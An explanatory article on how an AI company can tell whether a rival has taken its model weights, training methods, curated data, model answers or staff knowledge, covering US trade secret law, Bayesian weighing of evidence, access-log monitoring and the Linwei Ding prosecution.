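# How to tell whether a rival has taken an AI company's weights, methods or staff knowledge

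## What can be taken from an AI company, and where the taking leaves traces

Some of an AI company's secrets are stored in very large computer files, some in code and documents, and some only in the heads of staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. A competitor that obtained the right files, or the right answers to a few research questions, could avoid much of that cost.

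A dispute over such a secret is between an owner, whose secret may have leaked, and a rival, which may have it. Ordinary competition looks much like theft from the outside, because engineers change jobs, research papers circulate, and several companies often pursue the same idea at once. An investigator has to work out whether the rival took the secret or developed it independently.

### Models, weights and interfaces

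An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that such programs often come from learning on data. Today's leading models are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's copy of the state's law on large AI developers, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

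Training sets the weights. Developers feed the network examples, and when it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections to improve the next attempt. Pre-training, the expensive stage, runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the result, for instance by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. The network's architecture is how many layers it has and how they connect. Anyone who has both the weights and the architecture can run the model on their own machines.

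Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these are called open-weight models. Others sell access through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send questions directly. The model runs on the company's servers, which send back the answer, so the customer never holds the weights.

A model's answers are still useful to someone who wants to build another model. In distillation, a developer collects the outputs of a "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model. Distillation can help a company that is behind catch up, but it can't directly push the most advanced models further because it needs an existing teacher.

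### What a rival can take

Weights are the most complete thing a rival can take. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, treats them as the end-product of the owner's whole investment and warns that a thief could reproduce a model's capabilities without doing the underlying research, and could also remove its safeguards. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, says a competitor could reuse, fine-tune or serve a stolen model "at negligible marginal cost". "Negligible" is slightly too strong, because the rival avoids the cost of training but still pays for the chips that run the model.

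RAND (2024), an American research institute, estimates that the computing power to run a stolen model costs under half a US cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief would also need the model's architecture, but might infer it from the structure of the weights. The weights of a leading model already filled terabytes, so nobody can memorise them, and unauthorised copying is easier to monitor than the theft of a document. By RAND's count, based on press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, leading models had already leaked once or twice. Those copies circulated in public, but a rival that wanted weights for its own use would have no reason to post them.

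Source code and training methods are much harder to pin down. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also a RAND report, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. A training recipe may exist as code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories, and a thief can go after whichever copy is easiest to reach. What is taken can range from a valuable trick that fits into a few sentences to an entire training pipeline, which may run to tens of thousands of lines of code.

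Stolen weights also give a rival one model immediately, while a stolen method gives it a better way to build each new generation of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's preferences between answers to improve a model. A company that had obtained the technique before its publication would not have gained a model to deploy, but with chips, data and capable engineers it could have improved any language model it trained afterwards. Their report also indicates how much methods are worth in aggregate. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold reduction each year. That figure measures progress across the field, including published methods, so it doesn't show the value of any one secret.

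Methods also differ in how easy they are to detect. A subtle training trick may leave no obvious mark on the finished model, so an investigator may be unable to tell that a rival is using a stolen one. The general idea of a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, was visible to any attentive outsider, and a rival that uses it may have simply noticed it.

Data are less exclusive. Developers often scrape training text from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so two companies can end up with much the same raw material without any contact. The more distinctive asset is the dataset a company builds by filtering and labelling that text, removing duplicates, and collecting examples for post-training. This dataset is stored in files and databases, along with the code that produced it. A rival that copied the finished dataset would avoid that work.

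A model's answers are the only item on this list that the owner routinely provides to outsiders as part of its business. A single answer has little value, but a rival can distil the model by training a student model on a large number of them. Harvesting means collecting answers in bulk for this purpose, against the owner's terms. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It argued that competitors can gain powerful capabilities this way in a fraction of the time and cost of independent development. Anthropic also called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", which companies apply to their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

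Employees can also pass on what they know without transferring any files, and often without intending harm. RAND observed that engineers can carry an architecture in their heads. Participants in the workshop behind *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* thought that some of the most important ideas could escape through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A rival can also learn a working method from a new hire, or enough of one to avoid a long search.

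### What US law counts as taking

Trade secret suits have become popular in these disputes. Attorneys in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute this to fierce competition for engineers and the relative lack of other intellectual property protection for AI. The main federal statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which gave trade secret owners the right to sue in federal court.

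The Act's definitions appear in govinfo's *Title 18*, the official text of that part of the US Code. Almost any form of business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret, provided that

- the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and
- it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

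Unreleased weights, private source code and unpublished training recipes can all qualify as trade secrets, but weights that a developer has posted for download do not. Because the owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect the secret, its security practices become evidence. California requires large frontier developers to publish an account of how they secure unreleased weights. An owner could presumably cite that document in court, and so could a defendant if the owner's practices fell short of it.

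Misappropriation, the legal term for wrongful taking, is broader than theft. A company misappropriates a secret if it acquires the secret knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. It also misappropriates a secret by disclosing or using it without consent, if it knew or had reason to know that the secret came through someone who had used improper means or who owed the owner a duty of secrecy. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaching a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to breach one.

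Congress expressly excluded reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it), independent derivation and any other lawful means of acquisition from its definition of "improper means". A patent holder discloses an invention and in return can stop others from using it for a term of years, even if they invent it themselves. The owner of a trade secret discloses nothing and gets no such monopoly, so the law protects the secret only against dishonest ways of learning it. If a rival reaches the same method through its own experiments, the owner loses an advantage but has no claim. Proving that two companies' methods match is therefore not enough to prove misappropriation. Whether harvesting a model's answers counts as a lawful means of acquisition is in dispute.

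The same chapter of the Code, as reproduced by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, also makes trade secret theft a crime. The offence covers copying, downloading or uploading a secret without authorisation, and receiving or possessing one knowing that someone stole it. Prosecutors must prove intent as well as the act. Individuals face up to ten years in prison, or fifteen for the separate offence of stealing to benefit a foreign government.

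Hiring a competitor's employee is not misappropriation. People may take their skills and general experience to a new job, but they must still keep their old employer's secrets. Under the Act, a court may not bar someone from taking a job, and any conditions it puts on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". Some states have allowed trade secret owners to argue that a person in a similar job will inevitably disclose what they know, but California rejects this argument.

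An employee's move to a rival is, on its own, weak evidence that they took anything. Apple is suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for allegedly taking trade secrets to help it enter consumer hardware. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave that figure when it countersued in November 2026. Apple's original suit named two former employees, and Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports its later allegation that at least 11 more had kept or used its information. On these figures, Apple suspects about three in every hundred of those who moved. Both sides' numbers come from litigants, and Apple can only count the cases it has noticed.

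### Where the traces appear

Traces of taking can turn up in the owner's own systems, in the channel between owner and rival, and in the rival's products.

The owner's systems hold records of who opened, copied or uploaded what. The owner controls these records and can search them without anyone's permission, but they don't cover what happens outside the company. A log may show that an engineer copied the code base on a certain night but not what happened to the copy afterward.

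The channel is whatever connects the two companies, such as network traffic, customer accounts, resellers, shared suppliers, recruiters' messages and the people who move between them. Investigators most often identify the rival from evidence in the channel. Traces can also appear in the rival's products, which include its released models and software, and in its papers and patents. Outsiders can examine all of these, but innocent explanations are most common for similarities between products, which may come from a shared public source or from parallel work.

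| Kind of taking | Owner's systems | Channel | Rival's products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unusual bulk reading of model files | Very large transfer to an unfamiliar destination | Weights that match the owner's too closely |
| Code and written methods | Mass download from a code repository | Upload to a departing employee's personal cloud account | The same odd bugs |
| Data | Export of a whole curated dataset | Files passing through a shared contractor | Repetition of the owner's labelling errors |
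| Model answers | Near-identical prompts from many accounts | Proxy services and shared payment methods | Inherited phrasing or habits |
| Employees' knowledge | Reading outside one's own project before resigning | Several hires from one team | A matching method soon after a hire |

The evidence in some cells is much stronger than in others. Harvesting passes through the owner's own interface, so the owner can monitor it directly, while conversation may leave no trace in the owner's systems. None of these signs is conclusive, since a large transfer may be a routine backup and engineers often read outside their projects.

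These places also correspond roughly to what the owner has to prove in court. Records in the owner's systems bear on whether a person took something, the channel on whether the rival received it, and the product on whether the rival used it. A case can fail if the owner can't establish all three. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI after eight of its engineers and executives allegedly left for OpenAI in quick succession in 2025. According to Sarah Tishler's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, published by Beck Reed Riden, xAI alleged that two of the eight had copied source code and other confidential material, and that departing staff had been in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims against OpenAI, with leave to amend, because xAI had described what the employees did but had not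 alleged that OpenAI received the material or built it into anything.

Evidence that could fill such a gap tends to be in the rival's internal engineering records and development histories. An owner normally sees those only in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. To get that far, it needs a plausible case based on the traces it can already access.

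## How much a sign of theft proves

An engineer at an AI company accepts a job at a rival and, a week before leaving, uploads the company's training code to a private cloud account. The security team notices the upload, the company's lawyers write to the rival, and the rival withdraws its offer. In this hypothetical case, the engineer took the code, but the rival never received it and so can't have used it.

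Small changes to the story change the answer. The engineer might start the new job but leave the copy untouched in the private account, so the rival still has nothing. Or the engineer might send the files to a new manager, who saves them in a shared folder that nobody opens. The rival then has the code but hasn't used it. Or the rival's staff might rebuild their training system around it. The owner's record of the upload is identical in all four versions. It is good evidence that someone took the code, but it doesn't show which version is true.

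The version with the withdrawn offer resembles the case of one engineer in xAI's suit against OpenAI. He never started work at OpenAI, so, as Beck Reed Riden points out, the court had no basis to infer that the company used anything he allegedly took.

An owner needs to know whether its evidence supports the claim that a secret was taken, that a rival received it, or that the rival used it. Knowingly acquiring a stolen secret is misappropriation, so strong evidence of receipt may spare the owner from proving use. Use matters more to an owner that wants to know whether it has lost its technical lead.

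### From a sign to a probability

Few signs settle any of these claims outright, so an investigator has to judge how far each one should shift an opinion. Forensic scientists do this with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a sign is if a claim is true than if it is false. For the claim that the rival obtained the secret:

likelihood ratio = P(sign, if the rival obtained the secret) ÷ P(sign, if it did not)

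A ratio above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. If the ratio is exactly 1, the sign isn't evidence either way, however striking it looks.

Half of this fraction is easy to forget. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), a survey of the use of probability in court, gives the example of a child abuse case in which a prosecutor offers evidence that the child rocks back and forth, and that only 3% of non-abused children do so. This leaves out how many abused children rock. If 3% of them do too, the rocking is no evidence of abuse. An owner makes the same mistake if it argues that honest companies rarely improve as fast as its rival did, without asking how often dishonest ones do.

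The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the sign. The investigator's final opinion also depends on how probable the claim was beforehand, which is called the prior. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A form of Bayes' theorem then gives the rule for updating:

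posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In an example with invented numbers, an owner starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that a rival obtained its training code, which is odds of 1 to 19. It then learns that the rival has hired several people from one of its teams, and that the rival's next model is far better than its last. The owner judges the hiring 1.5 times as probable if the rival has the code as if it doesn't, and the improvement 3 times as probable. The odds become 1/19 × 1.5 × 3, or about 0.237. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, 0.237 ÷ 1.237, or about 19%, so even after both signs the odds are still roughly four to one that the rival doesn't have the code.

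Then a forensic team confirms that an engineer uploaded the code in bulk and afterwards joined the rival. The owner gives this a ratio of 20, which raises the odds to about 4.7 and the probability to about 83%. The upload is stronger evidence than the other two signs combined, and on its own would have raised the probability from 5% to 51%.

The prior is the least certain number in the calculation, because no count includes undetected thefts. The usual remedy is sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with other plausible priors.

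| Evidence so far (invented ratios) | Prior of 1% | Prior of 5% | Prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of hires (1.5) | 1.5% | 7% | 27% |
| Plus capability jump (3) | 4% | 19% | 53% |
| Plus confirmed upload by an engineer who joined the rival (20) | 48% | 83% | 96% |

With very strong evidence, the choice of prior hardly matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Minnesota paternity case in which an expert put the chance that a random man would match the child's genes at 1 in 1,121. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1,121, so any prior above roughly 0.8% gives a probability of paternity over 90%. The signs in the table have a combined ratio of only 90, so the probability of theft still ranges from about 50% to near certainty, depending on the prior.

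A ratio of 20 also doesn't mean that the odds of guilt are 20 to 1. People who read it that way commit the prosecutor's fallacy, confusing the probability of the sign if the rival is innocent with the probability that the rival is innocent given the sign. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, blood at a crime scene matches a defendant and would also match 5% of unconnected people. If the prior probability that the blood is the defendant's is 1%, the match raises it to about 17%, not to the 95% that people who commit the fallacy would conclude.

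The invented ratios can be compared with the verbal scale in the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales. At a ratio between about 1 and 3, the expert tells the court that the findings do not help to decide between the two accounts. Findings are "slightly more probable" under one account at ratios of 3 to 10, "more probable" at 10 to 100, and "much more probable" only above 100. On this scale, the cluster of hires does not help, the capability jump is borderline, and even the confirmed upload is well short of the strongest categories. The Regulator also thinks a single observation is unlikely to justify a ratio above 1,000 without a relevant, high-quality set of data.

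For most signs of theft from an AI company, the investigator will have no such data and must rely on judgement. Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, object to likelihood ratios in court for a related reason. According to Lab Manager's *NIST Urges Caution in Use of Courtroom Evidence Presentation Method*, they argue that a ratio is not a standardised measurement, has no single true value, and may differ substantially from one person to another. This is a good reason not to quote "83%" to a judge as if it were a measurement. It is a weaker objection to using the method inside an investigation, where writing down a ratio of 3 for the jump at least lets a colleague argue that it should be 1.2.

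### Signs with a common cause

The calculation multiplied the ratio for the hires by the ratio for the jump. That is valid only if the two signs are independent, meaning that once we know whether the rival has the code, seeing one sign doesn't make the other more or less likely. They almost certainly aren't. Even without stealing anything, a rival that has just raised a lot of money will hire more people, including some of the owner's staff, and buy more chips, so its models will improve faster.

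More invented numbers show how much this matters. Take 100 rivals that have the code and 100 that don't.

| Number showing the sign | Of 100 with the code | Of 100 without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of hires | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Capability jump | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Both, if the signs were independent | 36 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Both, if expansion drives them together | 40 | 16 | 2.5 |

Among the innocent companies, 16 of the 20 with a jump were also hiring heavily, because they were expanding. The combined ratio falls from 4.5 to 2.5, so a prior of 5% rises to only 12%, compared with 14% from the jump alone. The hiring evidence makes theft slightly less probable because it provides an innocent explanation for the jump.

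A witness made this error at a 1964 robbery trial in Los Angeles, telling the jury to multiply the frequencies of a beard, a moustache, blond hair, a ponytail and other features of the two robbers. The result was a 1 in 12 million chance that a random couple would have them all. The jury convicted Janet and Malcolm Collins. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction, partly because bearded men are more likely than others to have moustaches. The Forensic Science Regulator calls this kind of error "double-counting" and warns experts that it overstates the value of the evidence.

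An investigator can avoid counting the same evidence twice by taking the signs in order and estimating how probable each one is given those already considered. The confirmed upload needs the same care, since the engineer who joined the rival may be one of the people in the cluster of hires. If so, the owner has already counted that person's move, and the ratio of 20 should reflect only what the upload adds.

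### Five explanations to compare

So far there have been two possibilities: the rival obtained the secret, or it did not. For most real signs that is too coarse, because "theft" covers several different acts and "no theft" covers several innocent histories, and a sign may fit one of them far better than its neighbours. When a rival's model or method resembles the owner's, an investigator should compare at least these explanations:

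- **Copied files.** The rival obtained weights, code, documents or datasets.
- **Harvested answers.** The rival trained its model on answers it had harvested from the owner's.
- **Knowledge carried by staff.** Former employees of the owner brought know-how with them, whether general skill or secrets.
- **Published research.** Both companies drew on the same papers, open-weight models or public datasets.
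- **Independent work.** The rival found the method through its own experiments.

Suppose the rival's chatbot keeps using odd turns of phrase from the owner's chatbot. For each explanation, the table gives a prior and the chance of seeing the phrases if that explanation is true, both invented. The last column is the product of the two, scaled so that the column adds up to 100%.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of the shared phrases | Posterior |
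|---|---|---|---|
| Copied files | 2% | 90% | 11% |
| Harvested answers | 13% | 60% | 47% |
| Knowledge carried by staff | 15% | 10% | 9% |
| Published research | 40% | 10% | 24% |
| Independent work | 30% | 5% | 9% |

An owner that considered only two explanations, copied files and independent work, would find the phrases 18 times as probable under copying and would put the probability of copying at 55%. When all five explanations are considered, the probability of copying is 11%, and harvesting is the most probable explanation. Whether harvesting counts as theft is a legal dispute, and the probability of theft is 58% if it does and 11% if it doesn't.

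Either side can manipulate the likelihood ratio through its choice of alternative explanation. The accuser can compare its story with a bare denial, which the Forensic Science Regulator cautions tends to push the ratio up. The accused can invent a story that fits the evidence perfectly, such as an unknown third party who happened to choose the same variable names, and the ratio against that story will be 1. An assessor can counter such a story by giving it a very low prior probability and checking what else should be true if it were correct.

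These five explanations can overlap, since a company may read the literature, hire from the owner and harvest answers from the owner's model in the same year. Good evidence that it used published sources therefore doesn't rule out the other four. An investigator can get round this by asking about a specific component, such as a particular training trick, which is more likely to have come by a single main route.

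Forensic scientists make a related distinction between three levels of question: whether a trace came from a particular source, what someone did, and whether that was an offence. A test might answer the first by showing convincingly that a rival's weights derive from the owner's, but it would not show whether the rival broke in, bought the file from someone else or downloaded a leaked copy. Even knowing which of these happened would not settle whether the rival is legally liable.

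### Probability and confidence

Intelligence agencies also have to judge hidden acts from partial traces, and US agencies have written rules for reporting the result. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees those agencies. It requires analysts to assess plausible alternative explanations and, when they state how probable something is, to use fixed terms:

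| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts may add a level of confidence, which describes how much source material they have, how good it is and how well they understand the subject. Two investigators might both think it 80% likely that a rival received stolen code, one because of a single informant and the other because of server logs, a recovered laptop and several interviews. If the informant withdrew the story, the first investigator would have no basis for the estimate. To keep readers from confusing confidence with probability, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

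In practice, agencies have not separated probability from confidence consistently. In a paper released in 2024, researchers at the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, complained that the directive never defined its confidence levels, that agencies applied different criteria, and that analysts seemed to default to "moderate". They called probability and confidence "separate but not separable". In one of their invented examples, an analyst writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another, then states low confidence in the next sentence. The researchers reasonably consider this nonsensical, since an analyst with such poor grounds should not be almost certain.

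The 83% in the worked example counts as "very likely", but the prior was a guess and one upload provided most of the evidence. ODNI also asks analysts to explain how a judgement depends on its assumptions. An owner following that rule would report that the same evidence gives only a "roughly even chance" if the prior is 1%.

### Standards of proof

Most civil cases, including trade secret suits, require proof by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. Some weighty civil matters require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, and criminal cases require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts don't define these standards as percentages, but scholars who favour a probabilistic reading put them at more than 50%, 75–80% and about 95%, respectively. These scholars are a minority, and critics such as Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen argue that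 courts should instead accept whichever account best explains the evidence.

An owner can meet the civil standard of proof on each step in the chain of taken, received and used, yet fall short of it on the chain as a whole. Suppose the owner shows a 70% chance that the rival received its code and, if so, a 70% chance that the rival used it. The chance that the rival both received and used the code is then 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Common-law courts arguably treat a case as proved once the plaintiff has proved each part. One proposed solution, from the legal scholar Edward Cheng, is to compare the owner's whole story with each competing story separately. At 49%, "received and used" is more likely than either "received but never used" (21%) or "never received" (30%). Critics answer that the alternatives together are still more likely, at 51%.

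A court may also reject a high probability if it comes from the wrong kind of evidence. In a well-known puzzle, a bus runs someone down in a town where one company owns 80% of the buses. Most people feel that this figure alone shouldn't make the company liable. By the same reasoning, an owner couldn't win by showing that most companies in its rival's position harvest answers, without evidence that points to this rival in particular.

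A criminal case requires stronger proof, but what prosecutors have to prove may be easier to show. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), they must prove the act, the intent, and that the thief knew the act would injure the owner to someone else's benefit. They don't have to show that a rival received anything, so the engineer in the opening story could go to prison even if the owner's civil claim against the rival fails.

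A civil claim may fail before anyone weighs the evidence. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a complaint, the judge takes the alleged facts as true and decides whether they plausibly amount to misappropriation by that defendant. This test doesn't correspond neatly to any probability threshold. An owner that can allege only that its secrets were taken will fail it, as xAI did, and can't count on getting more time to investigate. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the judge refused xAI a six-month pause for further investigation because the company should have investigated sufficiently before suing.

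A company can act internally on much weaker evidence. Acting makes sense when the odds that the claim is true exceed the harm from acting wrongly divided by the harm from wrongly doing nothing. If a false conviction is nine times as bad as a false acquittal, the odds must exceed 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. But if missing a real theft would be nine times as bad for the owner as a wasted inquiry, the owner should start looking once the probability passes 10%. Given the hires and the jump, the probability is 12% even after allowing for their common cause, which is just enough to justify an inquiry. The obvious place to look is the owner's own access logs.

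## Signs in the owner's access logs and network traffic

Access logs can show that someone copied a file, when, and from which account. But large companies record far more than their staff can read. Google had the evidence of one theft in its logs for 19 months before anyone looked at it.

### What the logs record

Google's monitoring is unusually well documented because the prosecutors of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, had to prove that the company took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes those measures. Google logged what employees did on its network, including transfers to storage services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. It also ran data loss prevention software, which monitors what leaves the network. Google identified each device before letting it connect, and employees needed a second proof of identity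 to log in. Badge readers recorded who entered a building and when.

Google combined badge times, login addresses and authentication records in one database, which automated tools and human analysts reviewed. Combining these records can reveal contradictions between them. If an account logged in from one place while its owner's badge opened a door somewhere else, the system was supposed to generate an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team.

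Almost every entry that looks like theft has an innocent counterpart:

| Record | Suspicious entry | Innocent cause of the same entry |
|---|---|---|
| File access | Hundreds of design documents opened in a day | A new hire reading up on a project |
| Uploads | Files sent to a personal cloud account | An employee saving payslips or samples of their own work |
| Device connections | A portable drive plugged into a work laptop | A presentation at a conference |
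| Badge entries | Someone in the building at 2am | A deadline |
| Logins | A connection from an unexpected country | A family visit |

An entry also identifies only an account, a badge or a device. The investigator has to establish separately who was using it.

### Comparing people with their own past and their peers

A fixed limit on file access would not work, because opening 300 files in a day may be routine for an engineer who maintains a code base and very strange for a recruiter. Monitoring software therefore estimates each person's usual range and scores departures from it. The simplest score is:

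z = (today's count − the person's average) ÷ the person's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the number of documents an engineer opens usually varies from day to day. If an engineer opens 40 documents on an average day, with a standard deviation of 15, a day with 130 documents is (130 − 40) ÷ 15 = 6 standard deviations above the average.

Most days are quiet and a few are extremely busy, so daily counts don't follow a bell curve. If they did, a score of 6 would almost never happen by chance, but honest staff reach high scores much more often than a bell curve would predict. A company therefore has to set its threshold from its own past logs.

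Comparing staff with their peers removes some of these false alarms. If everyone on the engineer's team opened more than 100 documents that day because they were moving to a new system, the engineer's 130 is unremarkable. Peers also provide a baseline for new staff, who have no history. This method works poorly for someone whose job nobody else does. Comparison with a person's own past can miss a theft slow enough to look like their normal activity.

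### Why most alarms are false

Suppose two of a company's 5,000 staff are stealing secrets. An alarm that flags 95% of thieves and 1% of innocent staff (a 1% false-positive rate) will flag, on average, 1.9 thieves and 50 innocent people. Fewer than 4% of the 52 or so people flagged are thieves.

The alarm is strong evidence by the standards of the last section, with a likelihood ratio of 95% ÷ 1%, or 95. But the prior odds that a randomly chosen employee is a thief are 2 to 4,998, and multiplying them by 95 gives only about 1 to 26.

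The owner can improve these odds by making the alarm stricter or by monitoring a group with a higher proportion of thieves, most obviously staff who have resigned. The table shows a hypothetical case in which 100 people are leaving, including one of the two thieves.

| Who is monitored | Detection rate | False-positive rate | People flagged | Thieves among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 staff | 95% | 1% | 52 | 4% |
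| All 5,000 staff, stricter threshold | 60% | 0.1% | 6 | 19% |
| 100 departing staff | 95% | 1% | 2 | 49% |
| 100 departing staff | 95% | 5% | 6 | 16% |

The last row is probably more realistic than the one above it, because departing staff have innocent reasons to copy files, such as family photos on a work laptop. Monitoring only departing staff also misses thieves who stay. The stricter threshold misses 40% of thieves.

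The number of false alarms also depends on the period the false-positive rate covers. A rate of 1% per month produces about 600 false alarms a year at this company. If the software scores individual events, the rate has to be far lower. Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day, according to The Wire China, a news site that covered Ding's trial. Flagging one in every 100,000 would give the security team 60 alarms a day.

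An alarm is a good reason for a quick check. If the chance of theft is 4%, it is worth spending perhaps ten minutes looking up where the files went, but not seizing someone's laptop. Several alarms about one person can have a single innocent cause, such as a product launch.

### The Linwei Ding case

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. His job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about Google's own AI chips, the machines built around them, and the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer. He took these documents rather than model weights.

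He began on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. According to the indictment, he copied the contents of documents into notes on his work laptop, converted the notes into new files and uploaded those to a personal cloud account. The Wire China reports that he uploaded 129 files on the first day. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors said 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

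Over the same period he was involved with two other companies, and he told Google about neither. In June 2022 Rongshu, a start-up in Beijing, offered him a job as chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for running large clusters of AI chips. On 24 November 2023 he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing at an event run by MiraclePlus, a programme that funds and trains start-ups. In a document from that week, Zhisuan proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

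Google's monitoring software did not detect Ding's uploads for nearly a year. *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026) reports a Google security manager's testimony that Ding's copying removed the information that identified Google as the author. The software relied on such labels to recognise confidential material. The volume of data probably also made the uploads harder to detect, since the 129 files from the first day would be about one in 46,000 of the upload and download events that Google recorded daily.

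On 2 December 2023, while he was in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google's security team noticed. The Wire China reports that there were 66 files and that some contained information about Google employees, which made the team suspect that he was about to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted all confidential material, and the investigator closed the case.

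The alarm was correct, but Google accepted Ding's plausible explanation. Many employees do keep samples of their work, and an investigator who knows that most alarms are false has reason to believe an employee who says so. But Google's logs already showed the earlier uploads, and a search of Ding's history would have tested his explanation with little effort.

Google could also have caught Ding through his badge records. Ding had an intern scan his badge at the entrance to his building on 4, 6 and 8 December, while he was in China. His laptop's internet address should have revealed that he was abroad, and the "Impossible Location Signal" was designed to detect this kind of mismatch. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag it. The intern testified that employees often scanned badges for each other after Google began requiring office attendance. If so, badge records were unreliable,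 and a mismatch had a common innocent explanation.

A tip exposed Ding. He resigned on 26 December 2023, and within three days someone outside Google told the company about his presentation in Beijing. Google suspended his access, searched his past network activity and found the uploads. Security camera footage showed the intern using Ding's badge. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

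Discovery came just over 19 months after Ding's first upload. The logs contained much the same evidence before the tip as after it, but the tip gave Google a reason to search them for one particular person. A great many employees had an odd upload, but learning that Ding was secretly running a company in Google's own field raised the prior odds that his were theft.

### The verdict and later rulings

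On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. An FBI official quoted in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

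His lawyers had argued that the documents weren't trade secrets because Google had not protected them properly. They claimed that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Prosecutors said Google gave access to the trade secrets only to staff whose jobs required it, and the jury sided with them. Wide access also weakens logs as evidence, because if 160,000 people may open a document, a record that someone opened it means very little, and only the upload to a personal account stands out.

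The dates in the logs supported the prosecution's case for theft. In closing arguments, a prosecutor told the jury that Ding uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for technical details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Such a match is stronger evidence when the timing is close, because uploads spread over 11 months will coincide with some investor meetings by chance. In June 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria refused Ding an acquittal or a new trial on the theft counts, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

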